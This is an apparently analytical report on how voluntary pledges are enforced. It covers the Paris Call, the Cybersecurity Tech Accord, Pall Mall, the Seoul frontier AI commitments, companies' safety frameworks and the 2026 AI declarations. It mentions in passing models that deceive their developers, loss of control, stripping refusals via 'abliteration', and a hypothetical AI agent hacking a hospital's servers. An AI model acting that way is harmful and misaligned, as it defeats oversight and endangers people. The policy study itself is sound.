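In 2018, the year before the Christchurch Call, thirty-four technology companies founded the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a pledge about cyberattacks that only companies can sign. On 12 November that year, French President Macron launched a separate pledge, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which is open to states, companies and civil society groups. Fortune (2018) reported that the Paris Call came after years of failed international talks.

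### What the two texts promise

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord has four principles. Companies promise to protect all their users and customers, to oppose attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises", to give people the information and tools to defend themselves, and to work together on security. Under the second principle, they also promise not to help governments launch such attacks "from anywhere". This is the boldest part of the text because it limits what a company may do for a powerful customer. However, the Accord uses the phrase "innocent citizens", which nobody has defined, instead of "civilians", which is defined in the law of war.

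In the Paris Call, which the French Foreign Ministry published, supporters "affirm our willingness to work together" on measures with nine aims:

1. Prevent and recover from cyber activity that seriously harms people or critical infrastructure.
2. Prevent deliberate, substantial damage to the "public core" of the internet, such as the system that turns website names into addresses.
3. Strengthen the capacity to prevent foreign interference in elections through malicious cyber activity.
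4. Prevent the online theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage.
5. Develop ways to prevent the spread of malicious tools and practices.
6. Make digital products more secure throughout their life and supply chain.
7. Support better "cyber hygiene", meaning basic precautions such as installing updates.
8. Take steps to prevent companies and other private actors from "hacking back" at their attackers.
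9. Promote international norms of responsible behaviour.

A supporter therefore commits itself to cooperating towards these aims, not to achieving any of them.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) counted 370 founding signatories of the Paris Call, including 51 governments. The Council of Europe also counted more than 50 states, but its figures for states, companies and other groups add up to only about 270. By late 2021 the Call had more than 1,200 supporters, but growth then almost stopped. In April 2025 the Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace* listed 1,213 supporters: 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 civil society organisations and 706 companies.

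The Tech Accord had grown from 34 companies to 163 by 2025, according to its annual report, which also gives the figure as 158. About 60 per cent of the companies are in North America and only 5 per cent are in the Asia-Pacific region.

China and Russia did not back the Paris Call at its launch. In June 2025 they were still missing from its list of signatories, *The supporters*, as were India, Brazil, Israel and Iran. Some organisations had joined without their governments, including the Chinese company Huawei, the Russian company Kaspersky and the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The list also included Google, Microsoft and Facebook, but not Apple or Amazon.

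The United States joined the Paris Call in November 2021, at the same time as the European Union. The White House presented the decision as part of its work with other countries against cybercrime, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). The change of president probably explains both this decision and the one to join the Christchurch Call six months earlier.

### Life as a supporter

Neither text sets an entry test. The Paris Call website has a form for suggesting organisations to add to its list of supporters, which includes a recording studio, a cruise line and a Korean association of television shopping channels. Such organisations can suffer cyberattacks too, but their presence suggests that being listed is little evidence of expertise or good conduct.

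The founding text promised only two follow-up meetings, both in 2019. Supporters then set up six working groups at the 2020 Paris Peace Forum. The French foreign ministry asked the Tech Accord to lead the group on giving companies and civil society a bigger part in cyber diplomacy, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call*. Kaspersky's *Paris Call Working Group 6* (2021) describes six months of discussions on supply chains, which ended in a report with practical tools. Canada, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy championed a guide to countering election interference. The Paris Call (2022) later compiled advice on ransomware, the malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment.

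This was useful work, but supporters could ignore all of it. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* recommended a liaison hub and concrete goals for each group.

Tech Accord companies promised to "report publicly on our progress", and they have done so as a group, publishing their eighth annual report in June 2026. The 2025 report covers blog posts, contributions to UN talks and support for a digital version of the Red Cross emblem. It also includes a "thermometer" of conflict online, which stood at 101 degrees, just inside the range the group labels cyber warfare. The thermometer does not measure whether individual signatories kept their promises.

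Neither founding text provides a way to complain about a supporter, name one for a breach or expel one. Under the Paris Call's privacy notice, however, the organisers may take down public mentions of an organisation's support if the organisation deletes all its contact email addresses.

### Two promises and what would break them

Companies that sign the Tech Accord promise not to help governments attack the innocent, but the text defines neither "help" nor "innocent". Most people would say a company broke this promise if it found a flaw in its own software and, instead of fixing it, told an intelligence agency, which used it to read a newspaper's email. The case is harder to judge if the agency's target is a suspected arms dealer who later turns out to have done nothing wrong, or if the company only rents the agency some servers.

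The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's later summaries make the promise less clear. The 2025 report commits members "to not participate in offensive cyber operations", without mentioning whether the targets are innocent. The group's "about" page describes a commitment to "not knowingly undermining the security of the online environment", which would excuse a company that never asked what its customer was doing.

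The difference in wording matters for police operations like the one in early 2024, when authorities from ten countries disrupted LockBit, a ransomware gang. A company that helped police break into the gang's systems would have kept the 2018 promise, because the gang was not innocent, but would arguably have broken the 2025 version. The 2025 report welcomes the operation, so its summary of the promise was presumably not meant literally.

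In the newspaper example, the agency and the company would both have reason to keep quiet. The public would probably learn of the breach only through a leak or from a researcher who examined the newspaper's computers. The other signatories could then criticise the company, but nobody has the authority under the Accord to rule on the case.

One principle of the Paris Call asks supporters to take steps to prevent companies from hacking back, which means breaking into an attacker's systems, for example to delete stolen files. Hacking back is risky because attackers often work through other victims' computers, so a bank that retaliates may damage a hospital's server. A bank that supported the Call and hacked back would be acting against the principle's obvious purpose, even though the wording only concerns steps to prevent such conduct. The principle covers only hacking for private purposes,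 so it doesn't apply to a contractor that hacks for a government.

A government would most clearly breach the Paris Call by passing a law that allows companies to hack back. The law would be public, so any other supporter could object, but the government could reply that it had only affirmed a willingness to cooperate. A prosecutor could charge the bank under national computer crime law, whether or not it had supported the Paris Call.

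The Paris Call's own working group on norms, chaired by Microsoft, the security company F-Secure and the University of Florence, reported in *Advancing International Cyber Norms* (2021) that existing norms were "fuzzy" and that making non-state actors more accountable would be critical.

### The five questions and the missing overseer

| Question | Tech Accord | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the duty specific? | In extreme cases of helping a government attack bystanders | Rarely; a law permitting hacking back comes closest |
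| Does someone check it? | No | No |
| Can a body find a breach? | No | No |
| Does a cost follow? | Only bad publicity | Only bad publicity |
| Can outsiders read the record? | Annual reports on the group's work | The supporter list and working group reports |

A software company can remain a signatory to the Paris Call or the Tech Accord without doing anything, whereas ICoCA can expel a security firm that refuses to correct its faults. The Paris Call's low demands probably helped it attract some 700 companies, about four times as many as ICoCA has.

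Oversight would also be harder in this field. ICoCA's staff can visit a guarded mine, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to show an inspector its hacking contracts. Some of the Paris Call's other aims would be easier to check. If the text set a deadline for fixing product flaws, for instance, an auditor could test whether a company met it.

### Do pledges build norms?

Defenders of such texts see them as groundwork for narrower rules. In their view, a broad pledge gets governments and companies to describe a problem in the same terms, negotiators later turn part of it into rules, and licensing authorities or government buyers can eventually apply those rules to a company. Microsoft made a version of this argument at the launch, when it called the Paris Call "a stronger foundation for progress ahead".

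Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, including spyware that secretly gives a customer access to someone's phone. Its purpose is close to the Paris Call's fifth aim, on the spread of malicious tools. The French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) states that the process "builds on the work started by the Paris Call".

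The membership lists support that claim. Of the 14 industry participants listed in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), at least six also support the Paris Call, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook's parent company, Meta. The Tech Accord also contributed by publishing principles against hack-for-hire companies in *Cyber mercenaries* (2023) and commenting on the draft of Pall Mall's first code (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2025).

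The norm against spreading malicious tools is older than the Paris Call. The 2024 Pall Mall declaration traces it to a 2015 UN expert report and does not mention the Paris Call. France led both initiatives and might have started the Pall Mall initiative without the Paris Call. The Paris Call's most plausible contribution was to bring companies into a discussion that the UN had directed at states, and to get them used to meeting officials about it.

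### From a principle to a code

The second Pall Mall conference, held in Paris in April 2025, produced a code for governments. It had 21 supporters at first and 27 by October. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) is voluntary but far more detailed than the Paris Call. Under it, for example, governments that license exports of hacking tools should limit each licence to a specific user and a defined lawful purpose, and consider the risk of internal repression.

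Much of the code is weaker than that. Seventeen of its 47 practices commit governments only to "exploring opportunities" to act. One of these concerns excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, probably the penalty those vendors would fear most.

The third conference, in November 2026, added guidelines under which companies that develop, sell or finance the tools should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reported that governments, not companies, endorsed the guidelines, and that there are no penalties. The French foreign ministry insisted that a voluntary code "is not, however, an optional code".

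Support shrank as the texts became more specific. Eighty-one states back the Paris Call, and 56 of them have not backed the code. The code has 27 governments behind it, including Ghana and Kosovo, which are not in the Paris Call. Only 14 of the 43 governments at the November conference endorsed the industry guidelines, though others may join later, as six did with the code.

The companies that most need rules have also been missing. According to The Record, the vendors whose products had been linked to abuses were not at the 2024 launch, and the industry participants in 2025 included firms such as NCC Group and Thales, which do not sell intrusion services that help governments pursue critics abroad. Some participants complained that Britain and France wanted to restrict other countries' access to hacking tools while promoting their own industries.

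The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour under the code, though the code was barely a year old. The study also found spyware companies or their technical infrastructure in seven signatories, including the United States, France, Germany and Italy. Their presence does not prove a breach, because the code accepts that governments may use such tools lawfully.

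The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the norm-building defence. Over eight years, a one-line aim from 2018 has grown into detailed advice on licences and customers, but that advice is still voluntary. Critics want faster progress. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for a binding, enforceable framework. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that Access Now, a digital rights group, had pressed for mandatory "kill switches" that would let a vendor disable a misused tool.

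Export licensing is the most likely way for the advice to become enforceable, because many governments already have laws that let them refuse a licence or punish a company that exports without one. Brockmann (2026) explains in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* how the code's supporters can apply such controls to hacking tools. For now, it is hard to find out which of them do so. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research group that took part in the process, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but have no clear way to track or report them.

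## The Seoul commitments on frontier AI and what companies did

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits in advance on the risk their models could pose, and to hold back any model that exceeded them. The companies included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Samsung, along with smaller developers such as Mistral in France, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

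The UK government published reactions from outside experts with its announcement. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was glad that so many companies had agreed to set "red lines". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

### From risk assessment to a halt

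The text, which AGORA reproduces, names three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about how they do it. Eight numbered commitments spell these out. The first four form a chain:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
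3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", do not develop or deploy the model at all.

The other four commit companies to keep improving these methods, assign staff and money to them, publish how they carry them out, and explain what role, if any, outsiders play.

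Suppose a company's threshold covers helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, and tests show that its new chatbot could do this. The company would have to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and test the chatbot again. If testers kept getting past the filters, the company should not release the chatbot.

The company makes every judgement in this process. It chooses the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether its safeguards have worked. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but no one outside the company has to be able to do so. The commitments also cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models have fallen behind could argue that it has nothing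 to assess.

Each company had a duty, easy for anyone to check, to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was a policy on how the company would assess and limit severe risks.

### Who published a framework

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, so the Seoul commitments had little influence on the best-known frameworks. They probably had more influence on later ones, since they gave companies a deadline.

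| Position at | Who counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | The Midas Project | 6 of the 16 original signatories had fulfilled every component |
| December 2025 | METR | 12 of 20 signatories had a framework, 2 had other documents, 6 had nothing |
| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Of the 7 signatories it graded, Zhipu had no framework and Mistral lacked a full one |

The February count comes from the Seoul Commitment Tracker of The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, which announced its findings nine days after the deadline. The group gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy and, where there was evidence, for how well the company had carried it out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

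According to the tracker, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic addressed the risks that worry experts most, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers, but every company's thresholds were vague. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the result as six firms that "fully met" the commitments, four that partly complied and six that fell short. "Fully met" is generous, because the best grade was a B-. The six firms had covered each component, but the tracker still rated their thresholds as too loose. The grades are one campaign group's judgement, and a company could reasonably dispute the difference between a C and a D.

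By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, showed more progress, with frameworks from 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices rather than for frontier AI.

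01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no safety framework. In May 2024 Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, had said the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. Ten months after that summit, METR still listed no framework from Inflection.

The most recent broad survey is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, and seven outside experts did the grading. The index covers nine companies, including seven Seoul signatories. Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, although the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), had reported that it was working on a plan for existential risk. The institute told Mistral to publish a "full" framework. It did not grade the other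 four companies missing from METR's list.

Mistral received the lowest overall score of the nine. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalised open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safeguards, and that it was also risky to let a few companies decide in private what was safe for everyone. That is a fair complaint about some of the grading, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published framework. Meta had released open models for years and still published one, and the Seoul text doesn't exempt open models.

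### What the published frameworks contain

Publishing a framework fulfils the promise only if the framework contains what the Seoul text requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories had published frameworks with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

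Cohere appears on none of the three lists. Its framework deals with harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are mostly not the severe risks that the Seoul text addresses. Nvidia had a condition for halting development but, according to METR, no capability threshold to trigger it.

A framework may cover all the right topics and still commit the company to little. xAI's framework contains numerical thresholds, which are easier to test than verbal ones, but introduces them as measures that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute's experts found no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a release decision. Microsoft, by contrast, ties its decisions to risk levels but defines the levels in words, because it wants flexibility while the science is at an early stage.

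*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the same 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would score only 54 per cent, three times the median. Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether companies are following their own documents. The standard is severe, since nobody has decades of accident data on frontier AI, but that doesn't explain the gap between the median and the best existing practice, because companies could close it by copying one another.

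Companies had a better but still patchy record on their earlier commitments, made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, found an average score of 52 per cent.

### OpenAI and Meta compared

OpenAI and Meta both had conditions for halting deployment and development in December 2025, when METR quoted their frameworks. The clauses work differently.

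| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a threshold measures | Whether a model could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm | How far a model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophic scenario |
| Baseline for comparison | For help to novices with biological or chemical threats, the tools available in 2021 | Not fixed; depends on what else would enable the scenario |
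| Lower thresholds | At "High", no deployment until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk | "Moderate" and "high" depend on how much the model helps with a scenario |
| Top threshold | At "Critical", safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development too | At "critical", Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

Meta states the halt more plainly than OpenAI does. OpenAI's wording implies a halt, because a company without adequate safeguards could not continue developing the model, but the word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to decide when it has done enough. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the descriptions of each danger that the thresholds are based on. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's leaders can override that group.

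Meta's threshold depends on what other companies release, because it covers only models that "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. If a rival releases a model that gives novices dangerous help with biology, a Meta model with the same ability no longer enables the scenario uniquely, so it may fall below the threshold without having become any safer. OpenAI's clause is better on this point because its 2021 baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases a dangerous model.

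Meta also promised to protect the most dangerous models against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that wording, a company can leave out a safeguard it finds too expensive and still follow its framework.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks explicitly allow the company to do less if its competitors do. In the version of its framework released just before the Paris summit, Google said that its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every company with a comparable model uses them.

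Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the beginning, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. The first version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

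The Seoul text contains no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic widened its own five months after signing.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, for example. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

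In an appendix, Anthropic still promises delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
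- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.

Anthropic's firm promise to delay does not cover the case in which a competitor is close behind and careless, although the company would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic left this case out deliberately. It says that a careful developer could find itself pausing while others carry on without strong safeguards, and that this is likely enough to prepare for.

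The July revision also narrowed the meaning of "highly capable". The company will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools make research much faster but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace stays the same. It says the threshold is meant for runaway acceleration, which would be absent in that case. The definition is still hard for outsiders to apply, because it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

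### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that its tests were less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

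The other two reasons were external. Governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritising competitiveness. Later thresholds would also have required some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

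In place of the promise it dropped, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and gives its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause likely. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have had such serious consequences for the company. They think honesty about what the company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. But they worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will attract far less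 attention than a broken promise to pause would have, and that Anthropic is largely assessing its own work.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, as saying that Anthropic believes it must go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk are not keeping pace with what models can do.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute's reviewers said that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, which helps explain the strong wording. The changes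 themselves are easier to verify than their effect, at least for Anthropic, whose policy includes a log of every revision. It is less clear whether the other companies were following Anthropic, since Google had already made its safeguards depend on its rivals a year before the rewrite.

Anthropic makes a serious argument that one company's halt would not stop its rivals and might let the least careful developer take the lead. The Seoul commitments should have helped solve this problem. The leading Western developers and three Chinese competitors eventually made the same promise to halt, so none was asked to act alone. But the promise gave them little reassurance because no signatory could check whether the others would keep it, and several had not even published a framework.

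In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that no company has offered to go first, and that the proposals do not settle what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

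### Whether dropping the promise to halt is a breach

The Seoul text commits each company not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. A critic can argue that Anthropic's policy contradicts that commitment by allowing the company to go ahead because a competitor is doing so.

In reply, Anthropic can cite the preamble of the same text, which allows signatories' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. The promise to halt is in paragraph IV, so the preamble, read literally, lets a company revise even that promise if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic did explain itself at length.

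The literal reading is too permissive, because it would let a company drop all eight commitments by explaining why in a blog post and remain in good standing. The preamble is more naturally read as allowing new methods for reaching the same outcomes, such as better tests or different safeguards. On that reading, Anthropic's rewritten policy conflicts with the commitment, but the company would not breach it until it released or continued developing a model whose risks it could not bring below a threshold. The new policy relies less on fixed thresholds, which makes such a breach harder to identify.

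Failing to publish a framework is a much clearer breach than publishing a late safety report on a particular model. The commitments set a deadline for the frameworks, and a signatory with a frontier model and no framework by then had missed it. The companies also promised to report publicly on what their models can do and where they are unsafe to use, but the text does not say that they must do so before releasing the model.

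### The five questions applied

The Seoul text and a company's own framework give different answers to the five enforcement questions. Anthropic's is the most detailed example.

| Question | Seoul text | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the duty specific? | Yes on publishing a framework by a date; much less so on thresholds | Yes on reports and reviews; less so on how much risk is acceptable |
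| Does someone check it? | Nobody has that job; METR, The Midas Project and others do some of it unasked | An outside reviewer checks procedures about once a year |
| Can a body find a breach? | No | The company investigates reports from its own staff |
| Does a cost follow? | Only bad publicity | "Corrective action", which the company chooses |
| Can outsiders read the record? | The frameworks, where they exist | Risk Reports, with some passages removed |

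Anthropic's yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Auditors do similar work for private security firms, but the Seoul commitments have no equivalent of ICoCA's power to expel a firm. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report if it concerns a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a great deal, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. These experts may publish their disagreements, which makes their reviews more useful to the public than ICoCA's confidential self-assessments.

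Reputational pressure works only if people read the documents. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early reaction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the text but observed that people paid almost no attention to what such frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Trackers and indexes have since made it easier to check both. They have embarrassed some companies, but Zhipu and Mistral received poor grades in 2026 and remained listed as signatories. For the largest developers, the stronger pressure now comes from laws such as California's, which requires them to publish a framework and comply with it.

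## AI declarations made by companies and governments in 2026

Governments announced the Seoul commitments, but only companies made them. Heads of government and company executives both signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. The declaration came out of a meeting hosted by President Macron and attended by about 50 people, in person or by video.

Three other texts from 2026 combined governments and companies differently: a set of company commitments announced in New Delhi in February, an accord signed at the White House in September, and principles published at Buckingham Palace in December.

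### Who signed in Paris

The Dutch government lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Press counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported six countries and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's list has the same signatories plus Sakana AI. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list, probably because they signed late.

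The wording also varies slightly between versions. The Dutch text and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Macron wrote afterwards that it had produced commitments from everyone, which overstated the result, since the United States had signed nothing.

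### Commitments, recognitions and aspirations

The strength of each duty in the declaration depends on its verb. Signatories make a promise when they "commit" to something, but they express only an opinion when they "recognize" a need, and only a hope when they use "would" or "could".

| Subject | Who | Wording | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common framework for evaluating models | Both, with researchers | "are committed to establishing" | Commitment |
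| Shared technical standards and tools | Both, with researchers | "would be supported by" | Aspiration |
| Publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format | Both | "we agree to publish" | Commitment |
| Compliance with national safety standards | Both | "We commit to ensure" | Commitment |
| Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Recognition |
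| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Commitment |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" | Commitment |
| Independent evaluation of models | Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | Conditional commitment |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Commitment |
| Real-time monitoring and internal testing | Developers | "Recognize the importance" | Recognition |
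| Better reporting of serious incidents | Both | "recognize the value" | Recognition |
| A new mechanism for cooperating on incidents | Both | "exploring whether" it would help | Aspiration |

The common evaluation framework is meant to cover dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. The signatories set no date for it. They mention an existing international network on AI measurement that could help make results comparable, but do not assign it a task.

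All the declaration's signatories commit to complying with safety standards, backed by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The paragraph on developers contains a much weaker promise, to support outside evaluation where appropriate, in proportion to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under that wording, a company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that it doesn't have to start.

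The promise on shutdown mechanisms is firmer, and it covers models in training and internal use as well as released ones. But it only requires developers to be able to stop a model, and sets no level of danger at which they must do so. It also covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open-weight model that customers have downloaded. Developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove such a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests.

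The declaration is weaker still on incident reporting. Its signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but it doesn't define a serious incident, set a deadline or name anyone who must receive a report. If a signatory's AI agent broke into a hospital's servers and the company fixed the fault without telling anyone, a critic would have to rely on the company's separate promise to disclose known risks.

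### What a joint signature adds

The biggest difference from Seoul is the clause on national safety standards. Companies chose their own thresholds at Seoul, but in Paris they accepted standards that public authorities set or recognise, and oversight by those authorities. If Canada adopts such a standard, Cohere, a Canadian company, would have little basis for objecting to the principle. The declaration does not settle which country's authorities are "competent" when a company trains a model in California and sells it in Norway.

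Governments also promise the companies and their staff a channel for whistleblowers, but the absence of the United States limits its value. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could perhaps report a danger to an office in Paris, but the French government could do little to stop the company from dismissing that person.

Joint duties can also blur responsibility. The same "we" covers governments, which can ensure compliance by passing a law, and companies, which can answer only for their own conduct. If a model proves unsafe, the company can blame the lack of a standard and the government can blame the company. Researchers share the duty to build the evaluation framework, but the Dutch list includes no research bodies. The civil society signatories on the Canadian list include LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

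According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement. The objection is hard to dispute, since the text sets no shared limits on risk, creates no body to hear complaints and provides no penalty. Supporters can reply that the clause on national authorities allows enforcement through domestic law. This defence is reasonable where such law exists, but the governments only recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage and did not promise to legislate.

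### New Delhi: usage data and languages

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments resemble the Seoul text in form, since a host government announced promises that only companies made. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that leading frontier developers and Indian companies endorsed two voluntary commitments:

- They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments and researchers study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
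- They will strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South.

The promise on usage data is fairly easy to check, because a company either publishes findings or doesn't. The promise to "strengthen" testing is harder to check because it has no baseline. Neither promise requires a company to limit a dangerous model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped the commitments would lead to binding international agreements.

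The United States and China both endorsed the separate declaration that states adopted at the same summit. It dealt more with widening access to AI than with controlling the most capable models.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord followed a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the hack.

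The Paris signatories declared that no state or company can manage the risks of AI alone. The Joint Commitment has a different premise, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of control, all of which companies must set up themselves:

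1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
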